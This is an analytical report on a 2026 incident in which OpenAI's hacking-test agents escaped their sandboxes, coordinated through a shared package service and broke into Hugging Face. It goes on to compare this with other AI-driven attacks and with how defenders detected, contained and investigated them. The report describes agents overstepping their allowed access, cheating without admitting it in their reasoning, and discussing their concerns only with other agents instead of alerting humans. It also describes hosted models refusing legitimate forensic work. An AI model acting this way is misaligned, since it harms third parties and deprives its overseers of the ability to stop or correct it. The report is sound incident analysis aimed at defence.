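None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting the problem was not their job. Others thought they had no way to report it because no user was present in the test, but they did not look for a way. A few instead raised their concerns on the message board, which only other agents read.

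More agents may have recognised that they were breaking the rules than the transcripts show. AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their chain of thought, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it in 40% of cheating cases. The refusals are encouraging, but they were far too rare to protect Hugging Face.

### Who could have stopped it

OpenAI's staff could have ended the tests at any time, and they had reasons to do so before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI, the staff who investigated traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff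 advised that there was no need to stop the run.

When the package service failed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response let the tests resume. Colleagues had seen the message board in May and June, but the leaders did not understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI has accepted that it should have responded faster to some early signals, and is still reviewing why it did not.

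None of those warnings was about an attack on Hugging Face, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the attack before Hugging Face ended it. OpenAI already used AI monitors to check its models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it had not applied them to these tests. The agents got past the controls on their network access, but they had no monitoring of their reasoning to evade.

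## Judging whether criminals can do the same

The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents can carry out a serious attack without a person choosing the steps, but that doesn't mean criminals can do the same. OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model, with reduced safeguards and very large budgets. A gang with a ChatGPT subscription has none of these. Hanslovan's claim that autonomous attacks are no longer theoretical is weakest on this point.

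By December 2026 there was much more evidence than when the Huntress CEO spoke. Government testers had measured newer models, and hackers had used AI agents against companies in several countries. In the best-documented of these attacks, people still picked the targets, and British officials found that the agents were getting in through old weaknesses. No other public case was as inventive as the Hugging Face break-in.

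### What OpenAI's agents had that criminals lack

The biggest difference is the model. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran the internal research model, which only a few people at OpenAI ever used. OpenAI says it trained the model partly for persistence and teamwork between agents. It describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model's advantage did not come from its size. Other developers could train for the same qualities, and have good reason to, because customers want agents that finish long jobs.

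The agents also ran without the protections that OpenAI applies to its products, including classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous hacking work. OpenAI later tested its classifiers and found that they would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. Someone trying to repeat the attack through an ordinary account would therefore have to get past the classifiers.

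OpenAI's best-known figure about its safeguards, a hundredfold drop in attacks outside the ExploitGym task, has little bearing on criminals. OpenAI got that drop in preliminary experiments by replacing the brief, generic instructions it uses for testing research models with the instructions and software from its products. The product instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm.

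The experiment measured how often a model attacks something its user never asked it to attack, whereas a criminal would deliberately instruct it to attack. OpenAI's figure is good news for a company worried that its own coding agent might attack something unasked, but a dental practice can't use it to judge how well OpenAI would stop a customer who wanted to break into the practice's records. To find that out, testers would have to try to misuse the product and count how often they succeeded.

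The same goes for auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding product Codex in which another model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. But auto-review sometimes asks the user to confirm a risky action, and a criminal would agree.

Reasoning budgets are a weaker barrier than they appear, because OpenAI's limit on how long its customers' agents can reason applies only to its own products. People running an open-weight model on their own machines can let it work for as long as they can pay for the computing.

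Running hundreds of agents can be cheap. In July, AISI priced a long hacking exercise of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 700 runs would cost about $32,000 with GLM-5.2 and less than $1,000 with V4-Pro. This suggests that a successful ransomware gang could afford to run hundreds of agents. It is not an estimate of what the July attack cost, because OpenAI's agents ran a much better model and may each have used far more than 100 million tokens.

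### What criminals could already get

GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in July, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were running it. According to OpenAI, one of these agents ran code on a Hugging Face production server and obtained temporary credentials, but the systems blocked its attempts to go further. Another took a credential from the agents' message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

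Both agents built on other agents' work. The first reproduced an attack that an agent running the internal research model had developed, and the second used a credential already on the board. So a commercial model with reduced safeguards could repeat a new attack once another agent had worked it out. There is no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could have broken into Hugging Face alone. That may not reassure defenders much, since many criminals also depend on methods that others invented.

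The agents began much as a criminal would, with no inside knowledge of Hugging Face, and had to find its flaws themselves. They copied some of its private code, but only after two days inside. OpenAI concluded that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without access to the source code.

The internal research model was also probably not an outlier. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability should not have surprised anyone, whatever they thought of the decision to use it. Experts' assessments and results on hacking tests had already suggested that the leading models could carry out such an attack. If that is right, other companies' models with similar scores could probably do it too.

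The most useful models for criminals will be those they can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two of these, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer exercises, it matched a closed model that was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

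V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but its safeguards barely hindered the testers. Someone who has a model's files can often train it to stop refusing.

The gap may have widened since AISI's comparison, which did not include the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a similar lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series, but that comparison also used closed models from before April. If the gap has held at four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-5.6 Sol should exist by about February 2027. OpenAI wrote in August that outside models would "soon" be comparable, but gave no date.

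### How well models do in long exercises

AISI tests whether a model could manage a whole attack, which short tasks can't show, by building cyber ranges. These are simulated company networks where a model starts with a foothold and has to work its way through. The first widely cited range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

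In July, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The best open-weight model AISI had tested was therefore a long way from finishing an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The best closed models had already done so, and they improved quickly during the year:

| AISI's report | Exercise | Model | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
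| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first to complete Cooling Tower, and AISI pointed out that the improvement came from an update to an existing model rather than a new release.

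Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. The two Astra models had to find their own routes, which is closer to what an attacker faces at a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

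The result is limited because nobody was defending the network, and Thesis9 notes that a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public using the same models would not get the same results.

Even so, it makes the unreleased model a weaker reason to doubt that criminals could do the same. In July, one could say that the attack had depended on a model nobody outside OpenAI could use. Five months later, OpenAI was selling models that, with their safeguards off, could finish an exercise GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Nobody has published a comparison between the Astra models and the internal research model, but the internal model's level of ability no longer looks far out of reach. If open-weight models keep trailing by four to seven months, they will catch up with GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027.

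Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on security, had helped AISI design the ranges. It responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

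### Accidents at other companies

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all lost control of security tests in the summer of 2026, and their models reached real systems, according to Alexander Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The models mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

The best figures come from AISI's own accident. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The institute had been running a single hacking challenge with several models, 122 times in all. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet, across 10 of those runs. Nine of the 10 appear to have involved Claude Mythos 5, based on Anthropic's account of the accident.

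These accidents make it hard to dismiss the Hugging Face break-in as a problem with one model or one company's training. They are also evidence that an agent can get into real systems without finding new flaws. But they share the original case's weakness as evidence about criminals, because each began with a developer or a government institute asking a model to hack something.

Later models still show this behaviour. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in an environment simulated entirely by other AI models, so that nothing real could be harmed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model, with its classifiers off, made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. More accidents therefore seem likely wherever testers turn off the safeguards, but criminals don't need a model that picks its own victims.

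### Attacks that people intended

The first well-known case came eight months before the Hugging Face break-in. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on organisations. The group chose about 30 targets and got into a few of them. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in for a handful of important decisions.

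The attack was mostly autonomous, because Claude chose most of the steps. The group carried it out on a commercial model despite the developer's safeguards, so those safeguards slow attackers down but don't reliably stop them. Anthropic could at least see what was happening and close the accounts, but no developer would have been watching if the group had used an open-weight model.

A criminal case from 2026 involved even less human direction. In its July threat summary, Huntress (2026) described JADEPUFFER, an AI agent that runs ransomware attacks, in which the attacker locks up a victim's data and demands payment. Researchers watched it break into an environment they had set up, steal credentials, move between systems and encrypt a database without a human operator. It then wrote a ransom note that gave a well-known example Bitcoin address, so a victim's payment would probably not have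 reached the criminals.

JADEPUFFER is the closest example here to the adversary in CRN's headline. The agent carried out the technical part of the crime but failed at the part that makes money. That kind of mistake is easy to fix, so it would be unwise to rely on attackers repeating it. But the agent was attacking researchers who had let it in to study it, so its success is weak evidence of how it would do against a business trying to keep it out.

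Other criminals have given agents narrower jobs. *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, by Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, describes an attacker who used a dozen agents to test ways of getting past security software. The agents produced nearly 80 test programs in days instead of weeks. A person was in charge throughout, but the agents did a lot of skilled work that would once have slowed the attacker down.

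### The attack on ConnectWise

The case most relevant to Hanslovan's audience happened in October. ConnectWise sells software that MSPs use to manage their customers' IT, so a break-in there can spread to many small organisations. Attackers stole credentials for its Cloud Backup service, which copies data from customers' Microsoft and Google accounts, and used the service's existing permission to enter those accounts. ConnectWise had to shut down several services.

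On 21 October, Microsoft blamed the ConnectWise attacks on a group it calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, gives the fullest account of its findings. ARTEX is a program for testing a network's security by attacking it. It works with any AI model and coordinates a team of agents that can go from studying a target to copying its data with little human help. Its developer had published it for anyone to download.

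Microsoft found that the group had been using ARTEX since September against governments, banks, manufacturers and others. Most of its attempts failed. In several that succeeded, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

Many headlines led instead with the scale of the attack. Kapko (2026) reported in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that the attackers reached more than 2,250 tenants, which are organisations' separate areas of Microsoft's cloud, at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. This isn't evidence of autonomy, because an ordinary script without AI can try passwords that fast. The method was also crude, and nearly 98% of the activity ended with a response that the account was locked, a very old defence against password guessing. The three-hour break-ins are better evidence that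 the agents made a difference, although skilled people can sometimes work that fast too.

Huntress examined the attack using data from its own customers. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes "scripted tooling, steered by an operator", but the company said its data were consistent with an AI agent having driven the attack. Its findings therefore don't rebut Microsoft's account, which had not ruled out a human operator. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes the group as using ARTEX to "accelerate" the attack.

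The two companies' accounts are consistent if a person chose the targets and directed the campaign while agents and scripts did much of the work. Neither company has established how many of the steps the agents chose. The ConnectWise attack is therefore good evidence that hostile groups use agents against the companies that support small businesses' IT, but doubtful evidence that these groups no longer need skilled people.

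The cases differ most in how much a person did:

| Case | Who chose the target | What people did during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude, reported November 2025 | The hackers | Made a few important decisions |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | The agents | Nothing, after setting the test |
| AISI's accident, July 2026 | The agents | Nothing, after setting the test |
| JADEPUFFER, reported July 2026 | Not reported | Nothing |
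| ConnectWise, October 2026 | The hackers | Steered scripts and AI agents |

Agents chose real targets for themselves only in the accidents. In the attacks with a known victim and a hostile purpose, people decided who to attack and kept some control over how. There is little reason to expect that to change, because criminals and spies usually know what they want. The difference hardly matters to the victim, because an attack that a person starts and an agent finishes can do as much damage as one that no person planned.

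ARTEX has also spread well beyond one group. Greig reports that attackers used it against banks and other financial institutions in South Korea and Japan, and that researchers at the security company Zscaler found victims in dozens of industries. Its developer said on 8 October that ARTEX was meant for learning and authorised testing, and stopped publishing it, though that will do little about the copies people already have.

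### OpenAI's forecast

OpenAI wrote in July that it expected incidents like this to become "more commonplace" as models got better at hacking. By August, it predicted that attackers would develop groups of agents like the ones in July and deliberately use them for attacks more sophisticated than the one on Hugging Face. It called this "a credible near-term threat for enterprise organizations".

Its main argument is that attacks used to be limited in what they could do because skilled hackers are scarce, get tired and can follow only so many leads at once. A group of agents like the one in July doesn't have those limits, and anyone with a capable enough model could run such a group.

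OpenAI has an interest in describing the threat this way. If attacks like this are about to become widespread, its own accident looks less like a failure of one company's controls. OpenAI also offers AI models that defenders can use to protect themselves. But the prediction has held up fairly well so far. Within two months, attackers were using teams of agents against real organisations.

In late September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, as Martin reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

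*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports no figure from the agency for that rise. Some of the rise may come from investigators learning to recognise ARTEX. But the agency also has a plausible explanation. It thinks attacks have become cheaper because attackers can combine freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models, or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

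OpenAI's forecast has so far come true except for the sophistication of the attacks. The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new abilities. The attacks it was seeing were more numerous and persistent than before, but much less inventive than the July attack.

### The case that established defences can cope

Many security specialists think the July incident has made people too pessimistic. McKerchar accepts that it proved AI can hack, and calls it the best real example yet of an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. But he thinks it is "more of a containment story than an attacker story", because nobody had set out to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's sandbox was weaker than everyone had assumed.

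He also argues that the agents used familiar methods. They exploited flaws, stole credentials and used them to move further in, as human intruders have done for decades. Individual flaws were new, but a defence that blocks a general method of attack can work even against new flaws. Removing unnecessary internet connections and guarding logins closely can also work. McKerchar has an interest in this conclusion because Sophos sells security products, but the NCSC, which sells none, reached a similar one.

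McKerchar's most interesting argument is that AI will find stealth difficult, because there is no public collection of examples to learn from and training does not reward a model for going unnoticed. The agents in July were noisy, and he may be right for now. However, OpenAI's agents had little reason to hide from Hugging Face's staff, since they were mainly focused on an automated scorer. A criminal would ask for stealth, and the attacker whose dozen agents were testing ways past security software was already working on that.

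Huntress' earlier cases support the sceptics. Its *Reflecting on AI in 2025* describes an intruder who had apparently used AI to write a script for stealing credentials. The script was sloppy and noisy, and Huntress removed the intruder before they got further. The company concluded that AI could not make up for an attacker's lack of skill. But Huntress can only describe the intruders it caught, and they were using AI as a writing aid, not running agents, so its conclusion may already be out of date.

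Some of the best-known objections address whether AI will take over the internet or wipe out humanity, not whether criminals can carry out autonomous attacks. In Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), several specialists reject those predictions. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that the best models can't copy themselves and run in the wild because they need machines that exist only in data centres. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave no credible account of how a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

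They may well be right, but Hanslovan was not predicting an apocalypse. Criminals can download a smaller model or pay for access to a large one, so they don't need one that escapes from its data centre. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne is just as impatient with talk of doom, but he takes the incidents seriously and wants businesses to strengthen their systems.

Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cyber security agency CISA, told Johnson that companies can monitor their agents, restrict their permissions and detect odd behaviour. Those controls could have prevented the accident at OpenAI, but they work only if the people running the agents want to use them, so the victim of a deliberate attack has to rely on its own controls.

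The two camps agree more about basic defences than their headlines suggest. OpenAI itself wrote that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that strong logins, limited permissions and separated networks remain vital. The sceptics cite evidence that these measures still work. The NCSC's evidence shows that many organisations lack them, and that attackers can now find and exploit the gaps faster and more cheaply. A business with a weak password on an old account used to have a fair chance that no attacker would try it, but that chance is now smaller.

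Dustin Bolander runs an MSP and heads CyberDrain, which makes software for managing Microsoft 365. He made the same point about MSPs after the ConnectWise attack. He told Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, that MSPs could once make some mistakes and often get by on luck. He thinks the speed of AI agents has removed "any margin of error" for those that don't know the basics well.

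## Detecting and stopping such an attack in time

In July, the defenders at Hugging Face and OpenAI had to notice the attack, understand it, contain it and reconstruct what the agents had done. Hanslovan said of autonomous hacking, "There's no way a human's going to keep up with it." The agents' speed was a serious problem for some of that work, but for much of the rest, people had plenty of time and made the wrong decision.

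### How fast the agents moved

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions spanning just under 108 hours, an average of about 163 an hour, or 2.7 a minute. A person can enter commands that fast for a while, and a few people working in shifts could have matched the agents' average rate for the full four and a half days.

The rate rose from about 47 actions an hour on 10 July to 320 an hour on 11 July, or one every 11 seconds. The recovered actions are only part of what the agents were doing. Wijk and colleagues counted nearly 600 messages and files an hour, though many had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

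Most of the recovered actions failed, but an agent keeps trying other approaches after repeated failures that might lead a person to tire or look for an easier victim. Hugging Face told Fortune that agents let an attacker test many more routes and replace failed ones much faster. Each failure gives the defender another chance to notice the attack, but it also adds to the evidence that somebody has to read.

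Some of the actions mattered far more than others. According to noze, a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, because the account behind it had far more rights than it should have had. noze considers that old configuration mistake more valuable to the agents at that moment than all their zero-days. So the time between the important steps is a better guide to how long the defenders had than the number of actions per minute:

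| Time since the agents first got internal credentials | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | An agent had credentials from a production server (04:38 UTC, 11 July) |
| 26 minutes | The agent had shared them with the others |
| 11½ hours | An agent ran its own commands on a production server |
| 18 to 19 hours | Agents had administrator-level access to at least one cluster |
| 57½ hours | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cut network access |

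These times come from OpenAI and noze, whose accounts differ slightly on when the agents gained administrator-level access. OpenAI says the spread across several clusters took under 13 hours, measured from the event in the third row to early on 12 July.

A security team can do a lot in 11 or 13 hours, so the attack was slow enough for people to interrupt if someone was on duty and the right alert reached them. But 11 July was a Saturday, and a team that left its alerts until Monday morning would have missed the whole escalation.

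### Why Hugging Face noticed late

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security telemetry (records from its servers, accounts and networks) and pick out real warnings from the daily noise. The company said this system flagged the break-in by connecting several signals. That supports Hanslovan's milder claim that defenders need AI for routine detection.

Hugging Face's system did not connect the signs of the attack soon enough. noze reports that several of the company's security tools picked up these signs during the attack, but that the company did not link them or raise their severity as it should have. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training company SANS, similarly says that the agents' early probing produced low-confidence alerts, each below Hugging Face's threshold for escalation.

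Hugging Face's notice gives no time for the first serious alert, so it isn't clear how much of the 57 hours passed before it. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that its alerts didn't work well that weekend.

The main delay at Hugging Face therefore seems to have come before anyone had a clear alarm to act on. Lowering the alert threshold would have created a different problem, since a team that gets hundreds of false alarms a day soon stops investigating them carefully. AI is well suited to connecting weak signals because the work involves reading a lot of dull material quickly, and a person can still decide how to respond.

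Lee also recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and servers that no legitimate user has reason to touch. A single attempt to use one is strong evidence of an intruder, so the defender doesn't have to combine dozens of weaker signs. Decoys would probably have worked well in July, because the agents collected credentials wherever they could find them and tried them. A more careful attacker might try fewer credentials, but Lee argues that agents can't easily tell a decoy from the real thing. OpenAI has since begun adding decoys to its research systems.

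### Whether speed or judgement failed at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had weeks to stop the agents. The investigation of the scanning alert on 27 June uncovered the agents' message exchange, but the on-call staff let the test continue. A faster investigation would not have helped, because this one had found the most important facts. The staff may have thought that hacking was normal in a hacking test.

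Staff also responded quickly when the package service failed. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a fresh copy of the service online by 01:16 the next morning. They reported the flaw to the software's maker that day. But they treated the problem as a break-in to one service, when it was also a sign that agents were working together to escape their sandboxes. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight.

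Colleagues who had seen the message board in late May had the missing information, but either it did not reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests, or they did not see why it mattered. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". "Should have" is fairer, given what the staff had found on 27 June.

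In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) calls the case "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". He points out that security engineers have spent more than 30 years learning to assume that a sandbox will eventually fail, yet OpenAI connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared service with internet access. He is persuasive about OpenAI's mistakes, but the agents' ability was also a major factor, because they had to find new flaws in the systems of another company, which had not agreed to take part in the test.

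OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, even though agents regained administrator rights over the package service on 13 July. After learning of the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer on 17 July to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

Delangue told a reporter that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that its monitors had not covered these tests because the company had concentrated them on the work it considered riskiest, which combined advanced models with access to tools and sensitive systems. ExploitGym would also have fit that description once its agents could reach a shared service.

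On 19 July, speed was the problem. A security tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents were reading the 956 secrets in OpenAI's central store, and by 15:59 they had full control of a machine underneath the package service. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. That is not unusually long for investigating an ambiguous warning on a Sunday, but the agents did some of their worst damage to OpenAI in that time. Those hours are better evidence for Hanslovan's stronger claim than anything that happened at Hugging Face.

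Even then, OpenAI did not connect the alert with Hugging Face until the next day, when it reported the stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face also said that in its own investigation it had found an outside storage account the agents had used and the address of OpenAI's package service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story. Each company had part of the evidence, and they made the connection by comparing it.

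### Whether OpenAI's new monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it tested these newer monitors on records of the incident after adjusting them to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor should do well on the case its developers used to improve it, but it is much harder to know how well it would detect a different kind of attack.

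The claim is still plausible. Many of the July agents wrote openly that they were breaking the rules, so their reasoning contained plenty of evidence for a monitor to detect. But agents had reached the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, more than three days before they obtained Hugging Face's internal credentials. An alert "more than a day" before the break-in could therefore have come up to two days after they reached the internet, when they were already running an outside base.

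OpenAI also did not publish a false-alarm rate with the claim. Staff would have had to decide whether to stop an expensive test without knowing what was about to happen. If the monitor had raised dozens of false alarms that week, they might have dismissed the real one. Even an accurate alert would not help if people responded to it as they did on 27 June.

In the new system, simple detectors continuously check the model's internal activity as it produces text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning, its actions and their order. The system therefore relies less on an agent writing down what it intends to do, which is useful because models sometimes cheat without writing that they are doing so.

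OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, and whenever Astra models use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

### How Hugging Face contained the attack

Hugging Face shut the agents out on Monday 13 July by cutting network access. This is a sensible early step because it can stop an intruder from sending commands even before the defenders have found every server the intruder controls, though it may also interrupt legitimate work.

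Hugging Face then closed the flaws that the agents had used to get in. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, because an intruder could otherwise have used them to log in again after the company cleaned its servers, and began replacing many others as a precaution. It also tightened controls on what its clusters would run, to make it harder for another intruder to move from one server to the rest.

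Cleaning the servers was difficult because the agents had left behind pieces of code from their hacking test. According to Lee, the responders could not tell this code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. They rebuilt about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure from clean copies instead of deciding which files were dangerous. Rebuilding is more disruptive than deleting a few files, but defenders can do it without understanding everything the intruder did.

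The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee helped to write for the industry association, lists replacing credentials en masse and rebuilding servers among the measures that worked. Both are well-established practices that a prepared team can carry out quickly. The alliance still argues that basic security alone cannot stop autonomous agents. noze puts more weight on ordinary mistakes, such as accounts with too many rights, which Hugging Face could have corrected before the attack. The two views are compatible, since fixing those mistakes would have slowed the agents but might not have kept them out.

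Hugging Face also had some luck, because many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, had stopped early on 12 July. The number of recovered actions fell by about half that day. The attack was therefore already weaker when the company shut it out on 13 July, so that success doesn't prove Hugging Face could have contained the attack at its peak.

### How OpenAI shut its agents down

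OpenAI's second clean-up went much further than its first. On 5 July, it had repaired the shared package service so that the tests could continue. In the early hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut its research sandboxes off from outside networks and the package service, which it later removed from that environment.

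Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running the internal research model and its close relatives was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model and models derived from it. But on 29 July, ten days after the alert, staff had to shut down another version from the same family, which they had missed because it was handling little traffic. OpenAI has since been building a tool that can find and halt tests across the company by the type of agent or task.

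The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. In late August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Because the July agents were no longer running, these measures mainly gave OpenAI time to fix the conditions that had let the agents escape.

The most important change to OpenAI's response is a time limit. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

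Under the new rule, the agents should stop after an alert unless somebody can show that it is false. On 27 June, they could carry on because nobody had decided that they were dangerous enough to stop. OpenAI would have paused the test two weeks before the break-in if it had applied this rule to the scanning alert, which was not false. The rule's weak point is the definition of a false alarm, because someone who expects a hacking test to look alarming could still dismiss a real warning.

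On 19 July, the rule could have stopped the agents before they read the company's secrets at 14:43. If OpenAI had treated the 12:03 alert as severe, staff would have had to pause the tests by about 13:00, even allowing for both half-hours.

An hour would also be short enough to interrupt the other attacks with published timings. The quickest complete attack in AISI's Zero Energy exercise took more than five hours, and several of the ARTEX attackers' successful break-ins took just under three hours. OpenAI may need to shorten the limit as models get faster. It is already working on systems that would end a test automatically if nobody answered a page, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

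Automatic shutdown suits OpenAI's tests better than it suits most businesses. Pausing a test delays OpenAI's work and costs it money but doesn't cut off its customers. A hospital that automatically disconnected its servers after a severe alert could harm patients if the alert was wrong. Businesses can still automate smaller steps, such as isolating one computer or suspending one account, and let a person decide whether to shut down a whole service.

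### Reconstructing the attack

People could not have read all the evidence in time for it to help. At one minute for each of the 17,613 recovered actions, an analyst would need about 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, but reviewing one cluster a minute would still take more than two and a half working weeks. An action that the analyst first has to decode would probably take longer than a minute.

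Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze the attack log. They built a timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from misleading activity. The company estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days, but the estimate covers only the log analysis, not the whole investigation. The detailed timeline came out on 27 July, two weeks after the company locked the attackers out.

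The analysis also helped with containment. noze reports that the agents had encoded much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after decoding it. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found by the simple search, the agents could have been left with working keys. This is a good reason to replace credentials widely at first and work out the exact list later.

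AI analysis introduces its own errors. Lee warns that the agents left the test code that looked like rootkits among the evidence, along with long passages of their own reasoning, some of it mistaken. An AI model reading these records could mistake an agent's false belief for a real event. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Their investigation also used, by their estimate, about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. They were studying why more than a thousand agents behaved as they did. A business that has been broken into has a much smaller task, which is mainly to find out how the intruder got in, what they took and whether they still have access. People can check the evidence for those few conclusions by hand, even if AI has done most of the reading.

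Hanslovan is therefore right that people can't keep up with the reading, but his claim is much weaker when applied to decisions, such as the one OpenAI's staff made on 27 June.

### Choosing a model before an attack

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading hosted models, which run on their developers' computers, but the models refused to help. The work involved sending them large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

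Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, which avoided the refusals and kept the attack data, including live credentials, inside the company. It now advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Hugging Face has an interest in this advice because its business includes hosting open-weight models, but its experience strongly supports it. The company also said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

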